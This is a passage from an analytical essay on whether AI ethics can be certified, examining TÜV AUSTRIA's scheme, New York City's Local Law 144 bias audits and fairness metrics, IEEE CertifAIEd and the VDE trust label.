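The statistical side arguably rests on human judgement too, because readers will interpret the written description of the domain slightly differently. Schweighofer and colleagues deal with this by appealing to an "average informed user", modelled on the average consumer whom courts imagine in product liability cases. Perhaps an auditor could similarly ask what an average informed citizen would find justifiable. I doubt that this would work as well, because informed citizens can disagree about the central case, whereas informed users mostly disagree at the edges of a description, such as whether a dark photograph still counts.

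An ethical verdict could still rest on requirements that aren't numerical. The scheme already evaluates some requirements qualitatively, such as whether a person can step in and control the system. An auditor could likewise assess a written justification for automatic rejection without sampling anything, provided someone had first specified what a good justification must contain.

Some ethical concerns do fit the statistical test. "The tool shortlists men and women at rates no more than five percentage points apart" can be tested because it has a population of applicants, a recorded sex for each, a measure and a limit. The scheme calls for makers to choose a suitable notion of fairness, set limits before testing, justify any method they use to make the results fairer, and document what they find. The five-point limit still needs a basis, and Schweighofer and colleagues note that the field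 of algorithmic fairness generally leaves the question of what a fair decision is to philosophy, law and politics.

### What the ethics pillar contains

The summary of the ethics pillar has four paragraphs and fewer than 250 words. In two of them, Schweighofer and colleagues write that systems with far-reaching consequences deserve a thorough ethical analysis and discussion. They say the functional requirements already deal with bias and aspects of fairness, and that they cover issues like accessibility and discrimination "in a more holistic way" in the ethics chapter. The other two paragraphs are about data protection, including where the system processes personal data and whether it allows anyone to identify and track individuals.

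By contrast, the functional requirements have 13 sections, from the definition of the use case to the user guide. Each section lists mistakes that the auditors have seen in practice, such as using a test set too small to support firm conclusions, or training a system on data from German-speaking countries when it is meant for all of Europe. The ethics pillar has no such list. However, the functional section on operation includes one ethical mistake, which is that companies concentrate on technical performance and overlook ethical concerns.

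TÜV AUSTRIA has not published the full catalogue, and its auditors may well ask more about whether a system is justifiable than the published summary shows. But the summary gives no criterion for answering the opening question and no consequence if the answer is no. Winter and colleagues define a failed audit as inadequate fulfilment of "certain, precisely defined requirements". By that definition, a client can't fail the opening question until someone turns it into such a requirement.

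Ethics comes up once more, in a list of quality characteristics that a maker might specify for its system. Next to functional correctness and robustness, the list has "societal and ethical responsibility", which Schweighofer and colleagues describe as the extent to which people build and use a system in keeping with ethics and society's values, "ensuring fairness, non-discrimination, and respect for human rights". They mark it as both quantitative and qualitative, but don't say which parts are quantitative. The description starts with ethics as a whole but names only three specific aims. Fairness and non-discrimination are the easiest of these to express as numbers, so a maker who needed something to measure would probably start with them.

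For guidance on such characteristics, they refer to ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard that lists qualities for specifying and evaluating AI systems. The related characteristic is "societal and ethical risk mitigation", which concerns how far a system mitigates potential risks to society. This is narrower than acting in accordance with ethical principles, since a company can reduce the risks of a system that nobody should have built. The standard also sets no pass mark, so the maker and the auditor would still have to decide how much mitigation is enough.

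### What other schemes certified in 2026

TÜV AUSTRIA's ethics pillar may be thin, but several comparable schemes don't list ethics among their criteria. BSI, the British standards body, assesses a manufacturer's claims about performance, bias and robustness, as BSI's *AI Performance* explains, so if the manufacturer makes no ethical claim, BSI has none to check. In *AI Performance* (2025), a brochure for the same service, BSI promises to contribute to AI that is "ethical", one of seven adjectives it lists, but the client's confirmation letter covers "quantifiable metrics for performance, robustness and fairness".

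The facial recognition company Corsight has been through this process. BSI tested its software on controlled datasets and degraded data, checked it for bias, and reviewed how the company governs it over its lifetime, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*. These checks are useful, especially if the police are going to rely on the software, but they don't address whether the police should scan a particular crowd. Corsight's chief privacy officer, Tony Porter, is a former UK Surveillance Camera Commissioner and presumably understands this distinction, but he described an earlier BSI evaluation as a sign of the company's commitment to "performance, ethics, and reliability", according to Biometric Update's *Corsight first to complete BSI's AI facial recognition trustworthiness evaluation*.

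BSI has since moved further into disputed uses. In March 2026 the Dutch accreditation body temporarily accredited it to assess biometric systems, including software that reads emotions, under the EU's AI Act. BSI (2026) called biometric technologies "ethically sensitive" in the announcement, but its task is to check them against legal requirements. In October it launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). For language models, BSI promises tests against "defined, measurable criteria" and evidence that the outputs are accurate, relevant, safe and reliable (*AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*).

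The *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (also abbreviated BSI) sets criteria for security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias.

TÜV SÜD, a German testing company separate from TÜV AUSTRIA, launched its AI Essentials programme in November 2026. According to Hackett (2026), in *TÜV SÜD launches AI Essentials programme for responsible AI use assurance*, the programme is meant to help organisations establish "responsible, secure and trustworthy" use of AI. How much ethics "responsible" covers depends on the criteria behind it. TÜV AUSTRIA's partners also used the word that September in APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release for Trusted AI, where they listed robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and "responsible" use of AI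 but did not mention ethics.

England's Department for Education came closer to ethical criteria, also without using the word, when it updated its product safety standards for generative AI in schools in January 2026. The 13 headings in its *Generative AI* (2026) include security and privacy, but also cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The law firm Stone King explains in *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards* (2026) that the new sections reflect worries that pupils may hand their thinking over to the software, come to depend on it in place of real relationships, or come to harm when they use it in distress.

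Many people would call these ethical concerns. The department could treat them as safety requirements because it was writing for a narrow field, where most adults agree that software shouldn't manipulate children or replace their friends. It also has a mandate that a testing company lacks. In November 2026 ministers announced a certification scheme for educational technology that would cover AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special educational needs, and school management systems, as Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reported. The government will run the scheme itself and may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join, according to Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026).

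Turning such concerns into criteria will still take work. An assessor can check whether a tutoring tool tells a lonely pupil that it is her best friend, but would have to watch her for months to establish whether she has become dependent on it.

### The case for attesting only what one can show

The simplest defence of TÜV AUSTRIA is that a testing body should certify only what it can demonstrate. Anyone who doubts a finding of 299 clean cases can check it by drawing another sample, but there is no such test for an auditor's opinion that automatic rejection is acceptable. Putting both on the same certificate would give the opinion some of the test's authority. Winter and colleagues showed similar caution in 2021 when they preferred "reliance" to "trust" because reliability suits technical products better.

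There is also a commercial reason for restraint. The client pays the auditor, and a vague ethical criterion is easier to interpret in the client's favour than a count of errors. A company seeking an ethics certificate could look for a lenient auditor, but it would find it harder to get a different result from another auditor on the same 299 cases.

Schweighofer and colleagues make fairly modest claims for the certificate. They write that it ensures high development standards, good performance for the intended use, and robustness against risks such as bias, security threats and operational failures, but not that it ensures the system is ethically justifiable. Yet they open the same white paper by regretting how few practical schemes exist for certifying that AI is "safe, lawful and socially acceptable", and then present a scheme that has a pillar with "Ethics" in its name. A hospital manager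 who sees the pillars and the certificate could easily conclude that someone independent has judged the system acceptable.

TÜV AUSTRIA could avoid this without claiming more than it can show. It could require the maker to answer the opening question in writing. It could then publish the answer with the certificate and state on the certificate that the auditor has confirmed only that the answer exists. The hospital manager could then read the maker's reasons for letting software reject nurses unseen and decide whether they are good enough.

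## New York City's hiring audits: why fairness is what gets measured

New York City already relies on this kind of publication, but employers there must publish a table of numbers rather than their reasons. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software.

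Employers use such software because they get more applications than they can read. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year. Its figures appear in the public comments in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), a consultation on draft rules by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. The city decided to measure bias, although hiring tools raise many other ethical questions, such as whether they work and whether a machine should be turning people away at all.

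### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or rank people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If two companies use the same tool, and one gives its score 60 per cent of the weight in a decision while the other weighs the score and an interview equally, only the first needs an audit.

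The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Almost anyone else can do the audit, because the city keeps no list of approved auditors, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The employer must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

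### The impact ratio

The audit consists mainly of one calculation. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of the men and 70 of the women get through. The selection rate is 50 per cent for men and 35 per cent for women. The men's impact ratio is 1 by definition, and the women's is 35/50 = 0.70.

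An American employment lawyer would compare the 0.70 with 0.80, because under the *four-fifths rule* US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule isn't the legal definition of discrimination, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

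The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which can produce 23 ratios for one tool. Some are based on very few people. In one of DCWP's hypothetical examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American and Alaska Native women for interviews, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as these women do. If all groups this small are left out, every remaining ratio in DCWP's table is above 0.8. There are good statistical reasons for this exemption, but it means that audits provide the least information about the smallest groups.

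Even with plenty of data, the ratio can mislead. Fred Oswald of Rice University pointed out in his comment on the draft rules that selection rates of 1.5 and 2 per cent break the four-fifths rule, although they are only half a percentage point apart. Rates of 76 and 95 per cent satisfy it, despite a 19-point gap. An auditor who compared rejection rates in the second case would find 24 and 5 per cent, a nearly fivefold difference.

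Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. The auditor of such a tool calculates the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scores above it. Filippi and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics*, argue that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores most of the distribution. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each might score above the median, with those men all scoring 90 and those women all scoring 60. The impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0, but an employer who interviewed the top 50 applicants would meet only men.

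### What an audit leaves out

DCWP also illustrates its rule with a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In this example, 75 per cent of Hispanic men and 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median, so Asian women's impact ratio is 0.33. DCWP draws no conclusion from this number, because the law has no pass mark. DCWP states in its FAQ that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". The employer can publish the table and keep using the tool, unless another law prohibits it.

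DCWP doesn't discuss what culture fit is, either. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the score measures anything, whether it predicts good work, or whether employers should rank people this way.

The audits do not measure validity, which is a serious omission. A reporter who tested an AI interview app answered every question in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. If the app inflates everyone's scores equally, its impact ratios will be excellent. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company Parity audits hiring tools, wrote in her comment to DCWP that a tool that is always wrong about applicants might still look fair. A tool that picked names at random would have ratios close to 1 over enough applicants. O'Sullivan also warned that when an auditor pools results, a tool that treats women well in nursing and badly in engineering can look acceptable.

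The audit doesn't cover whether a tool is intrusive or disrespectful. A tool that analyses applicants' faces on video and a tool that reads their CVs could have identical ratios, though many applicants would object much more to the first. The union-avoidance tool from the first section would also do well if union sympathies were spread evenly across sexes and races.

Even some discrimination falls outside the audit. In 2023, the EEOC settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias, which involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. An auditor who compared only sexes and races could have missed this.

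A law against bias doesn't have to solve every other problem with hiring software, and discrimination laws still apply to these tools. DCWP passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. But people read more into the audits than they contain. Gerchick and colleagues quote 2023 news reports that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". They also found a vendor who wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

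### How employers responded

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for Wright and colleagues. They behaved like determined job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. (The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so other kinds of job may look different.)

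Wright and colleagues explain that outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might give it too little weight for the law to apply, or might have an audit and be hiding it. They call this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers who comply, *null compliance*. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of these said that the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York.

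Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors told the same research group in interviews that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, break that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Withholding a bad result would be rational, because the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a ratio of 0.70 on a company's own website could help someone win a much larger discrimination suit. So even without a pass mark, employers take a legal risk by publishing a bad result and have little reason to fear withholding it.

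Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in total. Of these, 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because an audit may contain more than twenty ratios and is included in the 53 per cent if even one of them is low.

More worryingly, Gerchick and colleagues found that in 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50 per cent of the most selected group, and another 50 applicants have no recorded race. The reported ratio is 0.90. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true rate for Black applicants would be 45/150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. The researchers calculated such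 bounds wherever they could and found that 70 per cent of the ratios might have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumes an extreme distribution of the applicants with missing data. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

The law allows auditors to use test data when there isn't enough real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found that some had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their audits had little to do with hiring. The researchers also found that 54 per cent of audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under DCWP's definition. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, so the first section's condition that competent assessors should agree was not met even for a calculation that takes one division. The rules also leave larger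 decisions open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors decide for themselves how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. Auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 per cent never reached DCWP. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

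*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes a test caller who was told to take the complaint to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these bias audits, so it benefits from stricter enforcement. The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence and where employers had posted the results, and an unfair tool would not have been a violation.

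DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Given null compliance, an agency that waits for complaints would see no such evidence whether or not employers were breaking the law. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller thought that DCWP may do so and rarely does.

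The law is still in force, and Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still warning employers about it in August 2026. Enforcement may become stricter under Sam Levine, who became DCWP commissioner in early 2026 and previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use. The city has also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026).

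The law has had some effect despite its faults. Wright and colleagues think its most promising result is that employers have had to discuss what their tools do and whether they need them.

### Why fairness and not the rest of ethics

Schemes presented as more than bias audits also emphasize fairness. TÜV AUSTRIA's ethics pillar, for instance, is detailed mainly on discrimination and data protection. This has several possible explanations, and New York's law is a good case for testing them.

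The simplest explanation for measuring fairness is that discrimination law already offered a way to choose which groups to compare and how. DCWP took its sex and race categories from a form on which employers report their workforce to the EEOC, and it describes its calculations as consistent with the EEOC's guidelines on employee selection. An official who wanted to test whether a hiring tool respects applicants would have had no existing categories or calculations to borrow.

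This explains much about New York's audits, but legal protection alone evidently wasn't enough to get a group measured. Discrimination law also covers age and disability, and the audits include neither. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes the short list partly to industry lobbying. The form may also have mattered, since it has boxes for sex and race.

Another explanation is that researchers had already developed ways to measure fairness. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) drew on 63 publications to find ways of scoring AI systems against the seven principles in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. They found that surveys of fairness were "the most advanced in providing quantifiable evaluation criteria". For the other six, which include human oversight, transparency and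 the well-being of society, they could often offer only starting points.

The supply of metrics probably influences what goes into certificates. The Fraunhofer catalogue, for example, could offer makers a choice of recognised fairness definitions only because someone had written them. But the supply of metrics explains Local Law 144 poorly. DCWP used an old ratio from employment regulation for tools that select people, and a new measure, which Filippi and colleagues consider worse than the alternatives, for tools that score them. Readily available data do not explain the city's choice of bias either, because records were missing in 83 per cent of the audits. Researchers may also have developed so many fairness metrics because regulators and the public were worried about bias.

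Public worry is a third possible explanation for why the audits measure fairness. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring. Scandals about biased software have identifiable victims and give politicians a reason to act. However, a problem can help prompt a law and still be left out of the audit. Consumer Reports lists the interview app that gave good marks for German among the concerns that led to Local Law 144, but the law contains no test that would catch it.

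The philosopher Thilo Hagendorff proposed a more general explanation in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), a comparison of ethics guidelines. He argued that developers tend to implement values such as fairness, privacy and accountability first, as technical fixes, because these are the easiest to express mathematically. Values such as care or social responsibility get less attention.

This accounts for the interview app, because it is easier to count how many women a tool selects than to establish what its scores mean. The same thing has happened within the EU principle of "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", which includes accessibility. The literature uses the three terms interchangeably, and McCormack and Bendechache's survey uses "fairness" for all of them. Fairness, the part of the principle that has formulas, has come to stand for the whole principle.

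Fairness is unusual in being both countable and unmistakably moral, so a company that wants to say something about ethics and needs a number for its report will usually end up with fairness. Mathematics alone can't explain this. Robustness is at least as mathematical as fairness, yet nobody offers a robustness test as proof of good ethics, and England's Department for Education put manipulation and emotional development into its standards for AI in schools, although neither is easy to count. Privacy comes close to fairness on both counts, but in Europe it already has its own body of law and its own specialists, so schemes tend to list it separately.

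*Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Freiberger and Buchmann, 2024) reports interviews with 14 experts, most of them from industry, about what a fairness certificate should cover. Two of the experts brought up "ethics criteria", which the paper classifies under functional testing as one of six ways to evaluate a model for fairness. This reverses the usual order in philosophy, where fairness is normally treated as part of ethics. The example shows how easily the two terms can be swapped once there is a checklist, but it is weak evidence, because the interviews were about fairness to begin with and one expert suggested extending the certificate to other principles of responsible AI.

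### Choosing between kinds of fairness

Substituting fairness for ethics may not replace a hard problem with an easy one, because Freiberger and Buchmann's experts didn't see fairness as a purely technical matter. Four of them understood it as equal outcomes for people who are alike in relevant respects. Five thought that a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, and six emphasised inclusiveness. Some held more than one of these views. Nine said that fairness depends on the use, and one gave the example of gender, which should make no difference to a hiring tool but may help a medical tool choose the right treatment.

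These definitions can conflict, and with some of them the conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a hiring tool shortlists some applicants and that we somehow know who is really qualified. Four quantities describe how it treats a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group's applicants who are qualified.
- *TPR*, the true positive rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists.
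- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool shortlists.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified.

Out of all the group's applicants, a share *p* × TPR are qualified and shortlisted, and a share (1 − *p*) × FPR are unqualified and shortlisted. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people on the shortlist for every qualified one. So

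(1 − *p*) × FPR = *p* × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this relation in a 2017 paper on software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. It means that once two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their base rates determine their false positive rates, and nobody can adjust these separately. Here is a tool with a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 for both groups:

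| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

Qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview in both groups, and shortlisted applicants are equally likely to be qualified. But an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. Group B's impact ratio is 20/50 = 0.40, so the tool would look very bad in a New York audit.

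The employer could raise the ratio to 0.80 by shortlisting 400 people from group B, but at most 200 of them would be qualified, so the PPV would drop to 50 per cent at best. Or it could shortlist only 250 people from group A and turn away at least half of that group's qualified applicants. Better software doesn't remove the conflict unless it is perfect. The conflict does disappear if the base rates are equal, which is one reason people argue about whether they are.

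Someone therefore has to decide which of these rates should be equal across groups, and there are reasonable arguments for each. Qualified applicants will care most about the TPR, because it is their chance of getting an interview. The employer will care about the PPV. The FPR seems least important in hiring, where a false positive is an unqualified applicant who gets an interview. But in a criminal court, a false positive is someone the software wrongly labels as likely to reoffend, so an FPR of 20 per cent for one group and 5 per cent for another would be the main complaint.

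The impact ratio ignores qualifications, which is less crude than it looks because the share of each group counted as qualified may reflect bias or earlier disadvantage. "Qualified" may be judged by a biased proxy, such as reviews by prejudiced managers. Or group B may have fewer qualified applicants because its members went to worse schools. Some people think an employer should not pass such disadvantages on, while others think it can only be expected to judge the applicants in front of it. By choosing the impact ratio, New York took the moral position that unequal selection needs explaining, whatever its cause, although this position appears in the rules as a calculation.

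### What this means for certifying ethics

One could conclude that fairness is harder to certify than it looks. An assessor can certify that a tool's impact ratios for sex and race are all at least 0.8, but must choose a definition of fairness before certifying that the tool is fair. On this view, schemes that assess fairness instead of ethics still rely on a contested value, even though they can express it as a number.

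The other, more encouraging conclusion is that public bodies could make other ethical requirements auditable too. Fairness was also contested, and it became auditable because public bodies picked groups and a formula. Suppose the city decided that no employer may reject an applicant before a human has read the application. An assessor could check the tool's records to see whether someone opened each rejected application, for how long, and whether they did so before the rejection. People would still disagree about whether the rule is right, as they do about the impact ratio, but the assessor could apply it.

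The second conclusion seems the better one for requirements about how a tool treats people, such as whether a human reads their application or whether they can contest a rejection. It is less helpful for the permissibility question. After New York had chosen the impact ratio, there was still something to find out, because nobody knew whether a given tool would score 0.7 or 0.9. If the city ruled that employers may score people for culture fit, the ruling itself would answer the ethical question, and an audit could only add whether a particular tool stays within it. The audit would also inherit any mistake in the ruling. (Anyone who thinks that ethics is only the sum of such criteria will not see this as a loss.)

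Much then depends on who makes the choice. DCWP held public hearings on two drafts of its rules and revised them after each round of comments from employers, software vendors, auditors, advocacy groups and others. Its final definition of "substantially" still lets many employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit. A process for deciding whether software may judge culture fit would face the same pressures, and applicants, who have the most to lose, would again be the least likely to take part.

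## IEEE CertifAIEd and the VDE label: ethics divided into parts

New York's audits cover one value. Two other schemes set out to cover ethics as a whole by dividing it into several values and assessing each separately. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional organisation, runs IEEE CertifAIEd, a programme that leads to a certificate. The German engineering association VDE has developed a label, similar to the energy label on a fridge, that shows a separate grade for each value.

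Privacy and transparency are easier to assess than ethics as a whole. But someone then has to combine the parts, and people disagree about whether they together amount to ethics.

### How IEEE CertifAIEd works

IEEE markets CertifAIEd as "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI". The programme has been about ethics from the beginning. IEEE describes it as a way to assess the ethics of AI systems, designed since 2018 with input from stakeholders around the world.

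There are four sets of criteria, which IEEE defines roughly as follows:

- Transparency covers the values built into a design and how open the maker is about its choices.
- Accountability means that people and organisations remain responsible for what the system does, even if it learns by itself.
- Algorithmic bias covers systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes.
- Privacy covers respect for people's private lives and public identity, "upholding dignity".

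The certification process has four phases. In the enquiry phase, the maker and the assessors agree on the system's ethical scope, complexity and impact. In ethics profiling, they work out how serious the ethical risks are and which criteria are relevant. The assessors then check the system against those criteria and examine the evidence. If the system meets them, the maker receives the certificate and the mark.

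Ethics profiling sounds like the point at which an assessor could tell a client to drop a project. But in its specification for algorithmic bias, IEEE uses the risk profile to decide how many requirements apply. A low-impact product has to meet the fewest, while a product that is likely to harm people's health, safety or welfare has to meet them all. (The published requirements for all the positive factors carry the high-impact mark, so it isn't clear from them what a low-impact product has to show.)

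Volunteers with backgrounds in law, computer science, auditing and other fields developed the criteria for the bias specification in 16 workshops. They drew a diagram of the factors that help prevent harmful bias, called *drivers*, and those that get in the way, called *inhibitors*. They included inhibitors because good intentions often fail for ordinary reasons, such as poor management or a lack of staff.

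They settled on six drivers. The organisation should be capable and well governed, explain clearly what the system is for, fit it to the setting where people will use it, justify any use of characteristics such as race or sex, monitor the system's behaviour, and correct bias that emerges later. The one inhibitor is a lack of transparency about how the organisation makes decisions. For example, a company must not use intellectual property as an excuse to block an investigation into bias.

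This is much broader than a selection rate. An auditor in New York could calculate an impact ratio without knowing whether anyone at the company would notice if it got worse.

### One requirement, from value to evidence

The driver about race and sex shows how the specification turns a value into something an assessor can check. The law generally forbids discrimination on these grounds, but IEEE points out that a medical system may need to treat men and women differently. A system may also need data on sex or race to correct for discrimination that enters through another factor. For example, the maker of a hiring tool might record applicants' sex so that the tool can stop marking down mothers for career gaps.

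| Step | What it means for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Value | The tool should be free of harmful bias |
| Driver | The maker needs a justification for using sex as a factor |
| Requirement | Identify the characteristics used, explain why this is appropriate, and show that alternatives were explored |
| Evidence | Documents that list the characteristics, give the purpose and reasoning, and explain what would happen without them |
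| Score | 1 to 5, where 3 is the typical pass mark |

The value gets more concrete at each step but also loses some of its content. The maker has to show that it explored alternatives, but the list of evidence doesn't mention them. A careful assessor would presumably ask about them anyway.

The last step is difficult because a score of 3 stands for "meets baseline requirements", but the scale doesn't define what a good enough justification is. Assessors can therefore disagree even though the requirement has admissible evidence and a numerical threshold. One assessor may accept the maker's reasoning, while another may give the same documents a 2, arguing that the tool could ignore career gaps for men and women alike.

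Training may help assessors reach similar judgements. IEEE said in 2024 that prospective assessors take a four- to five-day course, sit an exam and then submit a case for their competence.

IEEE is fairly frank about the limits of all this. The specification is not an IEEE standard, which would have required a formal consensus. Certification can't cover every eventuality, and without updates the criteria may drift away from current technology, law and culture. (IEEE 7000, which deals with ethical questions during design, is a separate document and is a standard.)

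### Vienna, and the certificates on offer in 2026

The City of Vienna is one of the programme's best-known clients. Peter Weinelt, the city's deputy director general, said Vienna had relied on IEEE's international expertise while developing a piece of software and "had our program ethically certified". He said the city did this because data security and data protection must come first when using AI.

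That is a good reason to seek a privacy certificate. But privacy covers perhaps one of the four sets of criteria, and he describes the result as ethical certification, so privacy is standing in for ethics here, much as fairness does elsewhere.

In November 2026 IEEE was offering certification for products, with a public registry of those that hold it. It also has a professional certification for individuals under the same name, listed among its training courses. An engineer with the professional certificate can build a system that no one has assessed, so a buyer who sees "CertifAIEd" in a sales brochure should check whether it refers to the product or to someone on the staff.

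IEEE tells companies that its product certificate can reduce their liability, set their product apart and help it sell. None of these claims is about whether applicants or patients are better off. Finding that out would require comparing certified products with similar uncertified ones, or studying the same products before and after certification.

### The VDE label: values, criteria, indicators and observables

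The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) proposed a label with grades from A to G for six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group, whose members included philosophers, computer scientists, engineers and social scientists.

The group used four levels to get from a value to a grade. *Values* are general concerns, such as justice. *Criteria* define when a value is fulfilled or violated. *Indicators* are questions that help determine whether a criterion is met, and *observables* are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst.

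The group stressed that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, and gave the example of a lake. Everyone wants good water quality, but people who drink the water and people who fish in it have different criteria. Both can use the phosphate level as an indicator, but a low level is better for drinking and worse for the fish. They could therefore agree on the measurement and still disagree about whether the water is good.

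Two years later, VDE turned the proposal into a specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), working with experts from universities and companies such as BASF, Siemens and SAP. The specification keeps the four levels but reduces the six values to five. It renames "justice" to "fairness" and makes environmental sustainability part of fairness instead of grading it separately.

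The word "ethics" also largely disappeared. In 2020, values expressed "a general ethical concern". Hauschke and Hildebrandt reproduce the same passage with "a general trustworthiness concern", and the AI Ethics Label is now the AI Trust Label. The Fraunhofer catalogue had gone through a similar change. In VDE's case, most of the values stayed the same despite the new name.

### From an observable to a grade

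Under the 2022 specification, an A counts as 0 points and a G as 6, so lower scores are better. The assessor picks an answer to each question, averages the scores within each criterion, and rounds to the nearest whole number. An A and a B average 0.5, which rounds up to 1, a B. The assessor then averages the criteria in the same way to get the grade for the value.

Fairness has three criteria. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool has done nothing about discrimination. It has not identified the groups affected, chosen a definition of fairness, adopted a metric or analysed its data for bias. The maker answers "no" to all seven questions about fairness during development and gets a G.

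The company does better on the environment. Its data centres run on 85 per cent renewable energy, which earns a C. It earns an A for publishing a full report on the energy used in training and updating it after the launch, and another A for recycling electronic waste. With a C counted as 2 and an A as 0, the average is 0.67, so the criterion gets a B. The company also monitors working conditions at its suppliers and used no outside workers to label its data, which earns an A for the remaining criterion.

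| Criterion | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness during development | G | 6 |
| Working and supply chain conditions | A | 0 |
| Ecological sustainability | B | 1 |
| **Fairness overall** | **C** | **7/3 ≈ 2.3, rounded to 2** |

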